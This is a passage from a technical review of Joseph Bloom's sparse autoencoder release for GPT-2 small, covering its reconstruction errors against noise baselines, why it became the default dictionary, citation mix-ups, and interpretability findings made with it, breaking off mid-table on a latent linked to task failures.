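Moving towards another real activation also changed the predictions sooner than moving towards a matched random one. Much of this effect could have come from removing what was already there, rather than from the model being especially sensitive to real features. Moving from x towards a target t meant adding a multiple of t − x, which partly erases x as well as adding something new.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, corrected this by using the difference between two other vectors, t₁ − t₂, so that the direction doesn't depend on x. They made one version with matched random vectors and another with real activations. Subtracting one real activation from another cancels their shared offset and, if activations are sums of features, leaves a mixture of features, some with negative strength.

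With this change, directions from real activations had almost the same effect as directions from matched random vectors. The earlier difference probably came mostly from subtracting x. Heimersheim added a note to the earlier post expressing less confidence in its result on sensitive directions.

Lee and Heimersheim repeated Gurnee's test on the Bloom release, again with 2 million tokens in sequences of 128. They confirmed that reconstructions did much more harm than isotropic noise at the same distance. The effects of both kinds of realistic noise were generally closer to those of the reconstructions, although the results varied considerably by layer. When they compared several SAEs at layer 6, including Bloom's, the reconstructions and both kinds of realistic noise had broadly similar average KL divergence, while isotropic noise had much less.

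The errors in this test were fairly large. Lee and Heimersheim give the average distance between two real layer-6 activations as 81.59. This implies a typical centred length of about 58, since the distance between two independent centred vectors is about √2 times their length. Bloom's SAE leaves 6.1 per cent of the variance unexplained at that layer, so its typical error has a length of about 14, roughly a sixth of the distance between two unrelated activations.

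They also tested single latents, using other dictionaries for layer 6. They chose latents that were inactive in the text and pushed the vector along those latents' decoder directions. This always had more effect than isotropic noise, but it had more effect than realistic noise only for some dictionaries. Latents from sparser dictionaries had larger effects. If every latent were a true feature to which the model is especially sensitive, we'd expect the effect to exceed that of realistic noise more consistently.

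### What is left of the gap

Gurnee's measurement stands, since Lee and Heimersheim reproduced it on the same SAEs. Calling the errors "pathological" is harder to defend, because most of the gap seems to arise from how little isotropic noise affects the model's output. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) go further in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* and describe the effect as disappearing with the newer baseline, but the result varies too much by layer to support that claim.

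Using a different baseline also doesn't change how much the reconstructions alter the model's predictions. Doing no worse than realistic noise is a modest achievement for an SAE, because one that kept the directions the model relies on most and lost only the rest should do less harm than noise spread over all the directions in which activations vary.

Neither realistic baseline perfectly matches the SAE's errors. An SAE probably reconstructs the highest-variance directions well, so its errors should be distributed differently from the activations. A closer comparison would rescale the SAE's error on one token and add it to another token's vector. This would show whether an error is especially harmful to the token on which the SAE made it.

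Yin and colleagues' fine-tuning of the layer-3 SAE also provides evidence, without relying on noise, that some of the harm was avoidable. The fine-tuning removed most of the rise in loss while barely changing the squared error. Because it used no L1 penalty, shrinkage may have caused part of the original harm.

### Activations built from latents

Another way to test the latents is to build new activations from them and see whether GPT-2 small treats these like real ones. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, did this with Bloom's layer-1 SAE. They took the vector at the last token of a 10-token text, found its active latents and swapped them for others with the same strengths. They chose the substitutes in three ways:

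- at random;
- from latents with similar firing rates;
- by firing rate and angle, so that the other latents kept their angles to the strongest one.

They then moved real activations towards each kind of target in 100 steps and recorded the step at which the model's final vector was changing fastest. Each step had a length of 0.5 in the fixed-step version and covered 1 per cent of the distance to the target in the relative version. They made 1,000 such moves for each kind of target. The KS statistic measures how much the distribution of the recorded steps differs from the distribution for real targets, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap.

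| Target | Mean step, fixed size | KS, fixed size | Mean step, relative size | KS, relative size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.21 | 0.00 | 51.65 | 0.00 |
| Covariance-matched random vector | 52.49 | 0.44 | 64.89 | 0.62 |
| Latents chosen at random | 51.30 | 0.39 | 55.25 | 0.19 |
| Latents chosen by firing rate | 49.88 | 0.31 | 57.07 | 0.27 |
| Latents chosen by firing rate and angle | 43.45 | 0.11 | 55.69 | 0.22 |

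The paper argues that an activation is more than a "bag of SAE latents" because, in the fixed-step results, the targets that preserved the angles came closest to real activations. The relative-step results don't support this. There, latents chosen at random score 0.19, slightly better than the 0.22 for the most carefully built targets, although the paper says the random latents do worse.

The distance between the starting point x and the target t probably explains much of the disagreement. The most careful method also requires the new top latent to point partly in the same direction as the old one, which keeps the target close to the starting point. When Giglemiani and colleagues dropped this condition, the fixed-step KS rose from 0.11 to 0.31, but the relative KS fell from 0.22 to 0.17. These tests also move along t − x, the kind of direction that Lee and Heimersheim found misleading.

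A second experiment gives better evidence for the paper's conclusion. Real activations sit on plateaus, where small disturbances have little effect on the model's output. In Heimersheim and Mendel's tests, rotating a real activation by up to about 40 degrees hardly changed the predictions. Giglemiani and colleagues started from each kind of activation, moved towards random vectors, and counted the steps until the final vector had moved by a distance of 20. Real activations withstood the most disturbance. Those built using firing rate and angle withstood about as much as random vectors, and those built using firing rate alone withstood the least.

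Reconstruction error contributed very little to the difference between real and synthetic activations. At layer 1, where the SAE explains about 98 per cent of the variance, the error seems to matter less to this difference than which latents occur together. The study tested only layer 1, and the SAEs at later layers leave much more of the variance unexplained.

The paper also reports that KL divergence stayed low at first and then rose sharply, even when the vector just before the model's output changed steadily. Gurnee's ratio of 4.5 therefore doesn't mean that the model's internal vectors changed 4.5 times as much.

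Newer work supports the idea that models resist small disturbances, but gives less support to the claim that SAE latents are the features this resistance protects. It uses contrastive directions, such as the difference between a model's average activations on English and on Mandarin text. *Evidence for feature specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that six larger models respond more strongly to these directions than to mixtures of them. In three of those models, *Finding features in Transformers* (2026) found that disturbances along SAE latents or random directions had to be much larger than those along contrastive directions to produce a response. These results don't come from GPT-2, but they weaken the argument that SAE errors do so much harm because the errors lie along the model's true features.

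### Errors that follow a pattern

If an SAE always misses the same features, its errors should be predictable from the original vectors. Without its latents for "plural noun" and "inside quotation marks", the toy SAE from earlier would lose everything along the second axis, so a matrix that keeps only that axis would predict most of its error.

Engels and colleagues looked for such patterns in Gemma 2 9B, a much larger model than GPT-2 small, using Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs. They fitted linear predictors on 150,000 activations from layer 20 and tested them on another 97,000. The predictors explained 86 to 95 per cent of the variation in the squared length of the error, and 30 to 72 per cent in the error vector itself. They checked that the result for the error vector did not come mainly from undoing shrinkage.

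The error vectors of wider dictionaries were less predictable, which makes sense if those dictionaries contain some of the features that smaller ones miss. At a fixed L0, the unpredictable part of the error stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew wider. This part also raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size. The authors suspect that the SAE itself creates some of it by getting the directions or strengths of features slightly wrong. A larger dictionary at the same sparsity would therefore reduce only part of the harm.

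They also found that large and small SAEs mostly reconstruct the same tokens poorly, much as Gurnee's difficult tokens were difficult at several layers. But these results don't show how much of the Bloom release's error is predictable. Repeating the test on GPT-2 small would take little compute, since the predictor for each layer is a 768 × 768 matrix and a bias.

### The harm on other text and tasks

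Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, measured the harm from Bloom's layer-6 SAE on 32-token pieces of C4, a collection of web text. They kept only the 64 strongest latents on each token, a mild restriction because the SAE averages about 50 active latents per token. The reconstruction raised GPT-2 small's loss from 7.189 to 7.385 bits. This 0.196-bit rise is 0.136 in the natural-log units used earlier, close to Bloom's 0.14. Both losses are high partly because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal mixed the model's predictions equally with uniform guessing, which adds about one bit for most tokens.

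The paper mainly aims to prove an upper limit on the intact model's loss using measurements made through the SAE. It counts a limit below the 15.6 bits of uniform guessing as a success. With 2,000 pieces of text, the strictest version gives 13.96 bits, which passes but is far above the model's actual loss. A less strict version gives similar limits for the six GPT-2 layers tested, which range from 0 to 10. The similarity is weak evidence that the SAEs are equally faithful, because the differences in loss between them are small compared with a limit of more than 8 bits.

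The authors also tried the layer-6 SAE on three multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Intact model | With the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 50% | 51.0% | 51.7% |
| PIQA | 50% | 61.4% | 60.4% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 34.3% | 33.3% |

The changes in accuracy are small, but GPT-2 small doesn't score far above guessing to begin with. It is close to guessing on WinoGrande, so we can learn almost nothing about the SAE from that result. On PIQA, the model's lead over guessing falls from 11.4 points to 10.4, and on HellaSwag from 9.3 to 8.3. If these drops aren't chance, the SAE removes about a tenth of that lead on each benchmark.

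## How did this release become the default?

The Bloom release became the usual set of dictionaries for GPT-2 small because it came out early and covered every layer, and because within a few months anyone could look up its latents on a website and load its weights with one line of code. This happened even though researchers knew by April 2024 that the release broke down on texts longer than 128 tokens and that its errors changed the model's predictions more than random errors of the same size did.

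### A website for the latents

At first, readers mostly had to download files to see the latents. Bloom had made dashboards, which show the passages where a latent activates most strongly, for about 18 per cent of the latents in the release. These covered every latent at layers 2 and 10 and the first 5,000 at layer 5.

Soon after publication, Neuronpedia's maker commented under *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* that the site now had pages for more than 3,000 latents at each of the twelve layers. These pages covered about an eighth of the release, and readers needed only a browser to see them. Visitors could also write their own explanation of a latent and have GPT-4 score it. The maker gave the example of a Star Wars latent at layer 5, where the explanation scored 96.

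The maker didn't know how to cite the work, so the upload was labelled RES-JB, for "Residuals by Joseph Bloom". The software name gpt2-small-res-jb has the same ending, as does gemma-2b-res-jb, a later set that Bloom's page *Gemma 2b Residual Stream SAEs* describes. Bloom added a link to Neuronpedia near the top of his post after a commenter suggested it. According to a later comment, all the latents were on the site. The post that announced Neuronpedia as a platform for SAE research, on 25 March 2024, linked to Bloom's post.

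Neuronpedia's maker expected these dictionaries to be temporary and planned to replace every layer once Bloom had fixed the training library. But replacing them became harder as more people used them. A corrected training run would number its latents differently, so latent 1681 at layer 5 would probably no longer relate to Star Wars. The labels that made the release useful, and any published remarks about numbered latents, would apply only to the old version, so people had a reason to keep using it despite its flaws.

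### One line of code

The dictionaries were awkward to use in February 2024. Bloom described the codebase as "pretty crazy right now". A user had to copy the repository, install its dependencies, download a weights file and give the file's location to a helper class, which then loaded GPT-2 small, the dictionary and some text. The weights were PyTorch checkpoints, which can depend on the program that saved them.

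SAE Lens, the library that grew out of Bloom's training code, made loading much simpler. The original weights came out with the post in February, and the model list on Bloom's Hugging Face account shows a reformatted copy by 8 April 2024. In the message attached to that upload, jbloom explained that loading the weights "won't require old code".

Users can now load an SAE in SAE Lens by giving the name of the release (gpt2-small-res-jb) and the name of the SAE (e.g. blocks.8.hook_resid_pre). The library returns the SAE, its settings and the firing rates of its latents. It also includes a public list of release names, so users don't have to know where the weights are stored.

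This makes very small projects practical. For *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran 300 prompts through GPT-2 small and Bloom's layer-8 SAE on a laptop in about ten minutes. Computing the statistics for all 24,576 latents took less than thirty seconds more.

### The name in other people's tools

The release name now appears in places unrelated to GPT-2. The Hugging Face page for Google's *Gemma Scope 2*, a suite of dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models, opens with sample code that gives gpt2-small-res-jb as an example release name and layer 8 as an example dictionary.

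The sample code at the top of Google's page loads Bloom's release, most likely because Hugging Face adds the same code to every repository that works with SAE Lens. The page for the reformatted weights from jbloom has identical code, and the example further down Google's page, in the part that Google evidently wrote, loads a Gemma dictionary. The shared code is therefore probably not an endorsement from Google, but it is still good evidence of a default, because it shows Bloom's release to people who came for a different model.

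Neuronpedia also steers visitors towards the release. On its GPT-2 small page, the boxes for jumping to a dictionary and to a latent both start with 6-res-jb, the release's layer 6 dictionary, filled in. Neuronpedia's maker also linked to layer 6 as the example when announcing the first upload. The page's search box, however, starts on a set of attention dictionaries, and its latent browser starts on an OpenAI dictionary for the attention step at layer 0.

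### The alternatives

Researchers had other dictionaries to choose from. Neuronpedia lists five further sets for GPT-2 small from December 2023 to July 2024.

| Date | Maker | How it differs from the Bloom release |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Two months earlier, and already searchable on Neuronpedia when Bloom's latents arrived |
| March 2024 | Researchers studying attention | Covers the output of the attention steps instead of the residual stream |
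| May 2024 | Apollo Research and Jordan Taylor | Uses end-to-end training, which also takes account of effects on the rest of the model |
| June 2024 | OpenAI | Covers four sites in every layer, at two dictionary sizes |
| July 2024 | Joseph Bloom | Covers only layer 8, to study how latents split as dictionaries grow |

Being first can't explain why Bloom's release became the default, because OpenAI's December set came earlier. Coverage alone can't explain it either. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) list 96 dictionaries in the June set, which cover all twelve layers at four sites: the residual stream in the middle and at the end of each block, and the outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps. At each layer, every site has one dictionary of 32,768 latents and one of 131,072, both larger than Bloom's.

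However, the June set arrived four months after Bloom's. At least nineteen other posts on the same forum link to Bloom's release post, and eight of them appeared before the end of April 2024. Not every link means that someone used the dictionaries (one of the eight posts, for example, is about gradient descent on the human brain), but the dates suggest that Bloom's release got much of its attention before either Apollo's set or OpenAI's second one was available.

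Bloom then made the competing sets easier to use too. Bloom's account hosts a copy of the Apollo dictionaries, and its page *GPT2 Small OAI v5 32k resid post SAEs* offers OpenAI's June dictionaries in a format that SAE Lens can load. After that, easy loading was no longer a reason to prefer Bloom's own release to OpenAI's. The remaining advantages of Bloom's release were probably its existing labels and the earlier results that researchers could compare new work with.

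Another researcher's set shows that more training data wasn't enough to win users. That researcher used Nanda's open-source code to train each dictionary on 1 billion tokens of OpenWebText, more than three times as many as Bloom used. The set covers resid_pre, the same point as Bloom's, and also the feed-forward outputs, in layers 0 to 11. It came with a demonstration notebook, but its description is only a few lines long and gives no L0, loss or other score. It also isn't on Neuronpedia's list, so users would have had to evaluate the dictionaries and interpret the latents themselves. This doesn't prove that labels made the difference, since the dictionaries may also have been worse.

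### Others used the same recipe

Some researchers used Bloom's settings, or very similar ones, but not the weights. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) traced how GPT-2 small handles brackets, repeated text and indirect objects. They needed SAEs for the attention outputs and transcoders, which are SAE-like networks that predict a feed-forward step's output from its input. Bloom's release has neither, so they trained their own.

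| Setting | Bloom | Ge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 24,576 | 24,576 |
| Learning rate | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| L1 coefficient | 0.00008 | 0.00008 (0.00012 for attention outputs) |
| Batch size | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Ghost gradients | Yes | Yes |
| Training text | 300 million tokens of OpenWebText | 1 billion tokens of OpenWebText |
| Sequence length | 128 | 256 |
| Decoder bias | Yes | No |
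| Correction for shrinkage | None | Fine-tuning after training |
| Time per SAE | About 3 hours | 20 hours |

Bloom does not appear in their references, so any copying has to be inferred from the settings. The matching learning rate and L1 coefficient are stronger evidence than the batch size of 4,096 or the dictionary 32 times as wide as the residual stream, which are both common choices.

The error term may be the best clue. Ge and colleagues say they normalise the squared error by the variance, but their formula divides it by the length of a centred vector. Bloom's code also divides by a length, and Marks made the same mistake in describing it. Two groups probably did not arrive at this independently, although both could have taken it from a third codebase.

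Ge and colleagues also changed parts of the recipe. They rescaled every activation vector to length √768 before training. Afterwards they deleted latents that fired on fewer than one token in a million, had a decoder vector shorter than 0.99, or never rose above a strength of 1. They then froze the encoder and retrained the decoder and a multiplier for each latent, which is close to the fix for shrinkage that a commenter had suggested to Bloom.

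Their training times show why most people would rather download a dictionary than train one. They trained 36 SAEs, for the 12 attention outputs and 24 points in the residual stream. Each took 20 hours on an A100 graphics card, for a total of 720 hours, not counting the transcoders. Bloom's twelve took about 35.5 hours in total.

### Why authors choose it

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* calls Bloom's set the "de-facto reference release" for GPT-2 small, but doesn't count the papers that use it. It gives two reasons for choosing layer 8. The attention heads that carry the name forward are in the later layers, and layer 8 is among the layers whose latents Neuronpedia has catalogued most thoroughly.

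The second, practical reason is that the method depends on the labels. It tests all 24,576 latents for a difference between the prompts where the model succeeded and those where it failed. A person then looks up each significant latent on Neuronpedia. Moghadasi and Ghaderi chose a strict statistical correction partly because someone would have to spend time looking up each false positive. With an unlabeled dictionary, they would have had to work out the meaning of up to 146 latents from scratch.

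Still, it isn't clear that layer 8 is better catalogued than the others. According to the same paper, every latent in the release has an automatic label, and Neuronpedia has pages for all twelve layers. Layer 8 may just be more familiar, because it is the example in the Hugging Face sample code and the subject of Bloom's July 2024 set. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) also used layer 8 for GPT-2 small, on the grounds that a late layer should have many features without being specialised for predicting the next token.

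Neuronpedia's ready-made labels may not have been tested. Its page *0-RES-JB 14492* shows two machine-written labels for a layer-0 latent. GPT-3.5 Turbo called it "specific numerical values", and GPT-4o mini gave a longer version of the same idea. Neither label has a score, so a visitor can't tell how well it predicts when the latent fires. The agreement between the two models is at most weak evidence that the labels are right, since both may have read the same example passages.

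### Lost credit

As the release spread, some authors used it without citing Bloom. In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) group latents by which tokens tend to occur together near their strongest activations. They use a single dictionary, which they call 6-RES-JB. They say it comes from the public "open-sae-soup" collection and cite a paper from OpenAI and another from Anthropic, but not Bloom's post.

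Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues use Bloom's dictionary, which they describe as a ReLU SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on the residual stream before the attention step at layer 6. The "JB" in their name for it stands for Joseph Bloom. Neuronpedia's *6-RES-JB* entry has the same details, lists Bloom as the maker and links to Bloom's reformatted weights.

Neither of the papers Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues cite describes this dictionary. Anthropic's paper studied a one-layer model, as they note. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* studied GPT-2 small, but at layer 8 and with 64-token texts.

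The mistake is unfair to Bloom, and it also means that someone who follows the citations won't find Bloom's post, where the comments explain that the dictionaries fail beyond 128 tokens. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues list their experimental settings in detail but give no sequence length, so a reader can't tell whether their test text stayed within that limit. If it didn't, some of the token patterns they found could come from latents firing incorrectly.

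Zhang and Wang make the opposite error by crediting Bloom with OpenAI's work. Their benchmark of more than 600 SAEs includes a family they call "JBloom OAI-v5" and describe as standard ReLU SAEs trained with OpenAI's method. These are the 96 dictionaries from June 2024, so the benchmark's "JBloom" results are not about the Bloom release. Bloom's page lists the dictionaries as OpenAI's SAEs, reformatted for SAE Lens, and Neuronpedia also credits them to OpenAI.

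The ReLU label is also doubtful. Zhang and Wang cite OpenAI's 2024 paper as the source of TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents on each token and set the rest to zero. If OpenAI used TopK for the June dictionaries, the benchmark has them in the wrong class. The effect could be large, because Zhang and Wang's paper describes only 117 other standard ReLU dictionaries (36 from SAEBench, 54 from a third collection and 27 that they trained), so the 96 from OpenAI would make up about 45 per cent of the class.

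Both mistakes are easy to make because the files include little information about where they came from. Bloom's account hosts dictionaries from three makers, so an address that starts with "jbloom" doesn't show who trained them. The model card that describes Bloom's recipe belongs to the original weights, but the reformatted copy, which Neuronpedia tells people to load, still had an empty card from jbloom in January 2025.

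A few details are usually enough to identify which dictionary a paper used. OpenAI's June dictionaries have 32,768 or 131,072 latents, while Bloom's have 24,576 and sit at resid_pre. Width and site aren't conclusive, because Ge and colleagues used the same width as Bloom and also trained SAEs on the residual stream before attention. The full release name, the hook point and the address of the weights together identify the dictionary unambiguously.

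## What have researchers found with it?

Researchers have used the Bloom release to find representations of weekdays arranged in a circle, latents that track a token's position, latents that make sense only in combination, and a latent that fires on most of GPT-2 small's mistakes at one task. One group has tried sorting latents by the text around them. Four of these five studies only observed GPT-2 small. The study of mistakes also tested whether removing a latent from the model's activations would improve its answers, and found that it did not.

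### How the weekdays formed a circle

Each latent stands for a single direction, so a dictionary suits a model whose features are single directions too. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need two or more dimensions at once. (Engels also led the study of SAE errors in Gemma 2, but this is a separate paper.)

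A group of dimensions doesn't count as one feature if it breaks down into simpler ones. Latitude and longitude are two features because they are roughly independent. Dog breeds might take up many dimensions, but they are many features because only one breed applies at a time. A circle doesn't break down in either way, because its two coordinates constrain each other and no narrow band across the plane contains most of its points.

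The search for such features has five steps.

1. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of decoder directions at one layer. This is just their dot product, since each direction has length 1.
2. Link the pairs above some threshold and treat each connected set of latents as a cluster. The authors also used spectral clustering, a standard method for cutting a network of similarities into groups.
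3. Run text through the SAE and, at each token, add up only what the cluster's latents contribute. Drop tokens on which none of them is active.
4. Plot the results using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most.
5. Score each plane on how strongly its two coordinates depend on each other and on how few points fit in a narrow band.

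The first two steps work because of the sparsity penalty. Four latents could cover a plane, as in the toy SAE, but a point halfway between two axes would then need two latents at strength 0.71 each, for a total of 1.41. A latent that points directly at it needs a strength of only 1. So the SAE tends to place many latents around a circle, and neighbours point in similar directions. With seven evenly spaced directions, one for each day of the week, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.62 and days two apart have −0.22. A threshold of 0.5 would link Monday to Tuesday but not to Wednesday, and the chain of neighbours would still join all seven.

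Researchers used Bloom's SAEs to show three circles in layer 7 of GPT-2 small, which represent the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century, each in calendar order. The circles are usually clearest in the second and third principal components, because the first measures how strongly the latents fire. With the first component included, the shape is more like a cone.

The researchers picked out these clusters by eye, then checked them against the scores. Among 1,000 clusters, the days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Combining the scores differently dropped the months to 105th. The researchers weren't sure why they hadn't found more interpretable features of this kind.

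The plots show sums of decoder directions, so they show the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. But the calendar order almost certainly comes from GPT-2 small. Ignoring rotation and reflection, seven points can go around a circle in 360 orders and twelve points in about 20 million, so the calendar order is unlikely to be chance. Nothing in the training loss would make an SAE put March between February and April unless the activations were already arranged that way.

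Finding the circle does not show that GPT-2 small uses it. The researchers gave three models problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and took each model's most likely day or month as its answer.

| Model | Weekday problems (of 49) | Month problems (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 7 | 12 |
| GPT-2 small | 8 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |

GPT-2 small has the circle but does no better than guessing, so the researchers used only Mistral and Llama, without Bloom's SAEs, to test whether the circle affects a model's answers.

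### Position latents at layer 0

Something similar happens with a token's position in the text. At layer 0, each activation is a token vector plus a position vector, so Chughtai and Lau could generate every possible input rather than a sample. For each latent, they averaged the activation over all tokens at each position and used the highest average as its position score.

Only about 50 of the 24,576 latents respond to where a token is and hardly at all to which token it is, while the rest do the reverse. Chughtai and Lau expected such a clean split only at layer 0, since attention mixes the two kinds of information in later layers.

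Before ReLU, the activation of a position latent rises and falls with position almost like a sine wave. Only the top of one wave rises above zero in the first 128 positions, so the latent fires on one stretch of text. Suppose, for illustration, that the pre-activation at position n is

cos(2π(n − 60)/256) − 0.9.

This is positive from position 42 to position 78. If the wave continued, the latent would fire again around position 316, beyond the positions used in training. That repeat could explain why this SAE encodes late positions as if they were much earlier ones.

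The first few positions have latents of their own, sometimes several each, while later positions share latents. The average is about one latent for every 2.6 positions. Position vectors for neighbouring tokens are very similar, and the sparsity penalty discourages separate latents for similar vectors. The position vectors come from GPT-2 small itself, but the count of 50 latents is specific to this dictionary, and Chughtai and Lau predicted that it would change with the size of the SAE.

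They also noticed that accurate labels for individual latents can leave out how the latents relate to one another. For example, the label "fires around position 60" doesn't show that the 50 latents lie along a smooth curve. They saw the same problem in the weekday latents.

### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

How much a reader loses this way depends on whether the space between the entries means anything. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved Mistral's representation of the day towards Tuesday, which they took as a sign that the circle could represent time continuously.

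In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. They averaged each model's activations for each weekday over many prompts and fitted a closed curve through the seven averages, without using an SAE.

They first moved the activation around this curve at layer 2, in equal steps, and measured how much the model's later activations and predictions changed. Both changed little near each weekday and quickly in between. The stable regions also extended towards and away from the centre of the circle, like seven spokes.

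They then looked for anything that the gaps between days might represent, mostly in Llama.

| Candidate | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock times | Shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, with neighbouring days 44 to 60 degrees apart |
| Time of day, by intervention | Move halfway to the next day and read the predicted hour | Less than 0.02 hours of change |
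| Uncertainty between two days | "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" | Activations move towards the centre along one day's spoke |
| Anything in ordinary text | 16-token web excerpts that end in a weekday | Seven separate clusters, once the shift shared by all seven days is removed |

In the first test, phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of about the same size. In the second, moving the activation the same distance in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but outside the circle.

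The results for steps are less certain than those for time. Part of the staircase comes from the model's tendency to predict weekday names. In GPT-2 XL, the staircase was clear mainly for movement along the curve. Gupta and colleagues also point out that a week has only seven days, so a continuous quantity such as colour could behave differently.

They didn't test GPT-2 small. If it works like the larger models, their result is good news for the Bloom release, because a separate latent for each day would capture most of what the activations contain. Someone reading the latents would still miss the calendar order, which appears only in the angles between the decoder directions.

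### Latents that fire together

Labels can also mislead when a latent's meaning depends on which others are active. In *Compositionality and Ambiguity* (December 2024), Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom examined whether single latents are the right unit to interpret. They grouped latents in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B by how often they fire on the same token, whereas Engels and colleagues had grouped latents by direction.

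If two latents each fire on 1 token in 1,000 independently, they should fire together on 1 token in a million, or about twice in a sample of 2 million. Some pairs fire together far more often. The authors measured this with Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one does. If one latent fires on 100 tokens and another on 50, with 30 in common, the similarity is 30/120, or 0.25. To reduce noise, they ignored GPT-2 activations below 1.5. They then removed the weaker links between latents until no connected group had more than 200 latents.

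Most latents were not grouped with any others. The researchers also compared SAEs with 768 to 49,152 latents at layer 8 and found that in larger SAEs, pairs of latents fired together less often and groups were smaller. This suggests that much of the overlap comes from having too few latents rather than from GPT-2 small itself.

One group in the release's layer-0 SAE has eight latents for the days of the week. Seven of them each fire on one day. The eighth, latent 8838, is a hub connected to the other seven, and its role is clear only in combination with them. GPT-2's vocabulary has separate tokens for "Friday" with and without a leading space.

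| Token | Active latents in the group |
|---|---|
| "Friday" after a space | Friday |
| "Friday" with no space | Friday and latent 8838, about equally |

So latent 8838 seems to mark a missing space. But anyone who looks it up on Neuronpedia will see mostly examples of "Tuesday" and will probably label it a second Tuesday latent. The researchers found similar hubs at layer 0 for months, spellings in "-ise" and "-ize", words in "-ist" and "-ism", and pairs such as "German" and "Germans".

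The tokens themselves are a property of GPT-2 small, but how these latents divide them up depends on the dictionary. A different SAE could have had fourteen latents, one for each token.

Clarke and colleagues also describe two groups of latents at layer 8. One fires inside short web addresses, and its latents together seem to track how far into the address a token is. The other fires on "how", and several of its latents are active when the text could be either a question or a statement. These examples come from Bloom's July 2024 set, so they aren't findings about the twelve-layer release, even though one SAE in that set has the same width as those in the release.

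The authors think that some groups combine latents to build a meaning, as with the missing space, while others reflect ambiguity, as with "how". In the comments under *Broken Latents*, someone suggested using the hub shape to recognise the first kind, but admitted that the web-address group doesn't have a hub. Even within groups, most latents made sense by themselves. It is therefore sensible to check which latents usually occur with a given latent, though this won't often change its label.

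### Comparing latents by the text around them

Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues compared latents by the tokens that appear near them. They ran 78,749 tokens of artificial text, including code, web addresses, emails and prose in several languages, through GPT-2 small. They chose 2,048 layer-6 latents and turned each into a graph.

1. Find the tokens on which the latent is more active than its own median.
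2. Take a window of text around each of them and keep the 30 most frequent tokens as the graph's nodes.
3. Link two nodes if their tokens appear together at least three times.
4. Give each node a number for how often it appears with others, then average it with its neighbours' numbers three times.
5. Count how many nodes end up with each number.

Two latents are similar if these final counts are similar. The counts don't include the tokens themselves, so a graph of brackets and commas could match a graph of English words with the same pattern of links.

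The researchers sorted the latents into ten groups and labelled each latent by its most common tokens, for example as symbolic (mainly punctuation and digits) or alphabetic. Purity is the share of latents whose label matches the most common label in their group.

| Basis for grouping | Overall purity | Purity of alphabetic groups |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs | 0.760 | 0.516 |
| Decoder directions | 0.754 | No such group |
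| Counts of nearby tokens | 0.854 | 0.749 |

An overall purity of 0.754 is no better than the score from putting all 2,048 latents in one group. When symbolic latents are the most common kind in every group, purity equals the share of all latents that are symbolic, so about 75.4 per cent of these latents must be symbolic. The graphs score 0.006 higher, a difference of about 12 latents. Their one alphabetic group has 161 latents, and barely half of them are alphabetic.

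The paper presents the graphs as a complement to simpler methods, since plain counts of nearby tokens scored higher on every measure. Its best evidence that the links matter is that the alphabetic group disappeared when the authors removed them. But the group also disappeared when they used directed links, so its appearance depends on how they build the graph.

The large share of symbolic latents probably reflects the unusual test text more than GPT-2 small itself. Code and web addresses are full of punctuation, and a latent for a word in a piece of code will have brackets and quotation marks nearby. The study also included only latents that fired on at least 0.1 per cent of tokens, a rate that Bloom's guide treats as the upper end of the healthy range, so its results cover only the more frequently active latents in one dictionary.

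### The latent that seemed to predict mistakes

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* is the only one of the five studies that links latents to right and wrong answers. Its 300 prompts test indirect object identification (for example, whether GPT-2 small answers "Mary" when John is the giver). The prompts combine 29 names, eight objects, eight places and four sentence patterns. GPT-2 small got 239 right and 61 wrong.

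For each prompt, Moghadasi and Ghaderi averaged the activation of each layer-8 latent over the last three tokens. They then compared each latent's averages for failures and successes. They used Welch's t-test to get a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the latent had nothing to do with failure. Cohen's d gave the size of the difference in standard deviations.

With 24,576 tests and the usual cutoff of 0.05, about 1,229 latents would pass by chance. The Holm–Bonferroni correction prevents this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and applying stricter cutoffs. The smallest must be below 0.05/24,576, or about 2 in a million, the next below 0.05/24,575, and so on until one misses its cutoff. That p-value and all larger ones fail. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5 per cent.

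The correction left 146 latents. The strongest was latent 17491, with a d of 2.93 and an average activation 56 times as high on failures as on successes. Neuronpedia labels it as being about cryptographic keys, which makes more sense once we split the prompts by object.

| Prompts | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Object is "the keys" | 42 | 3 |
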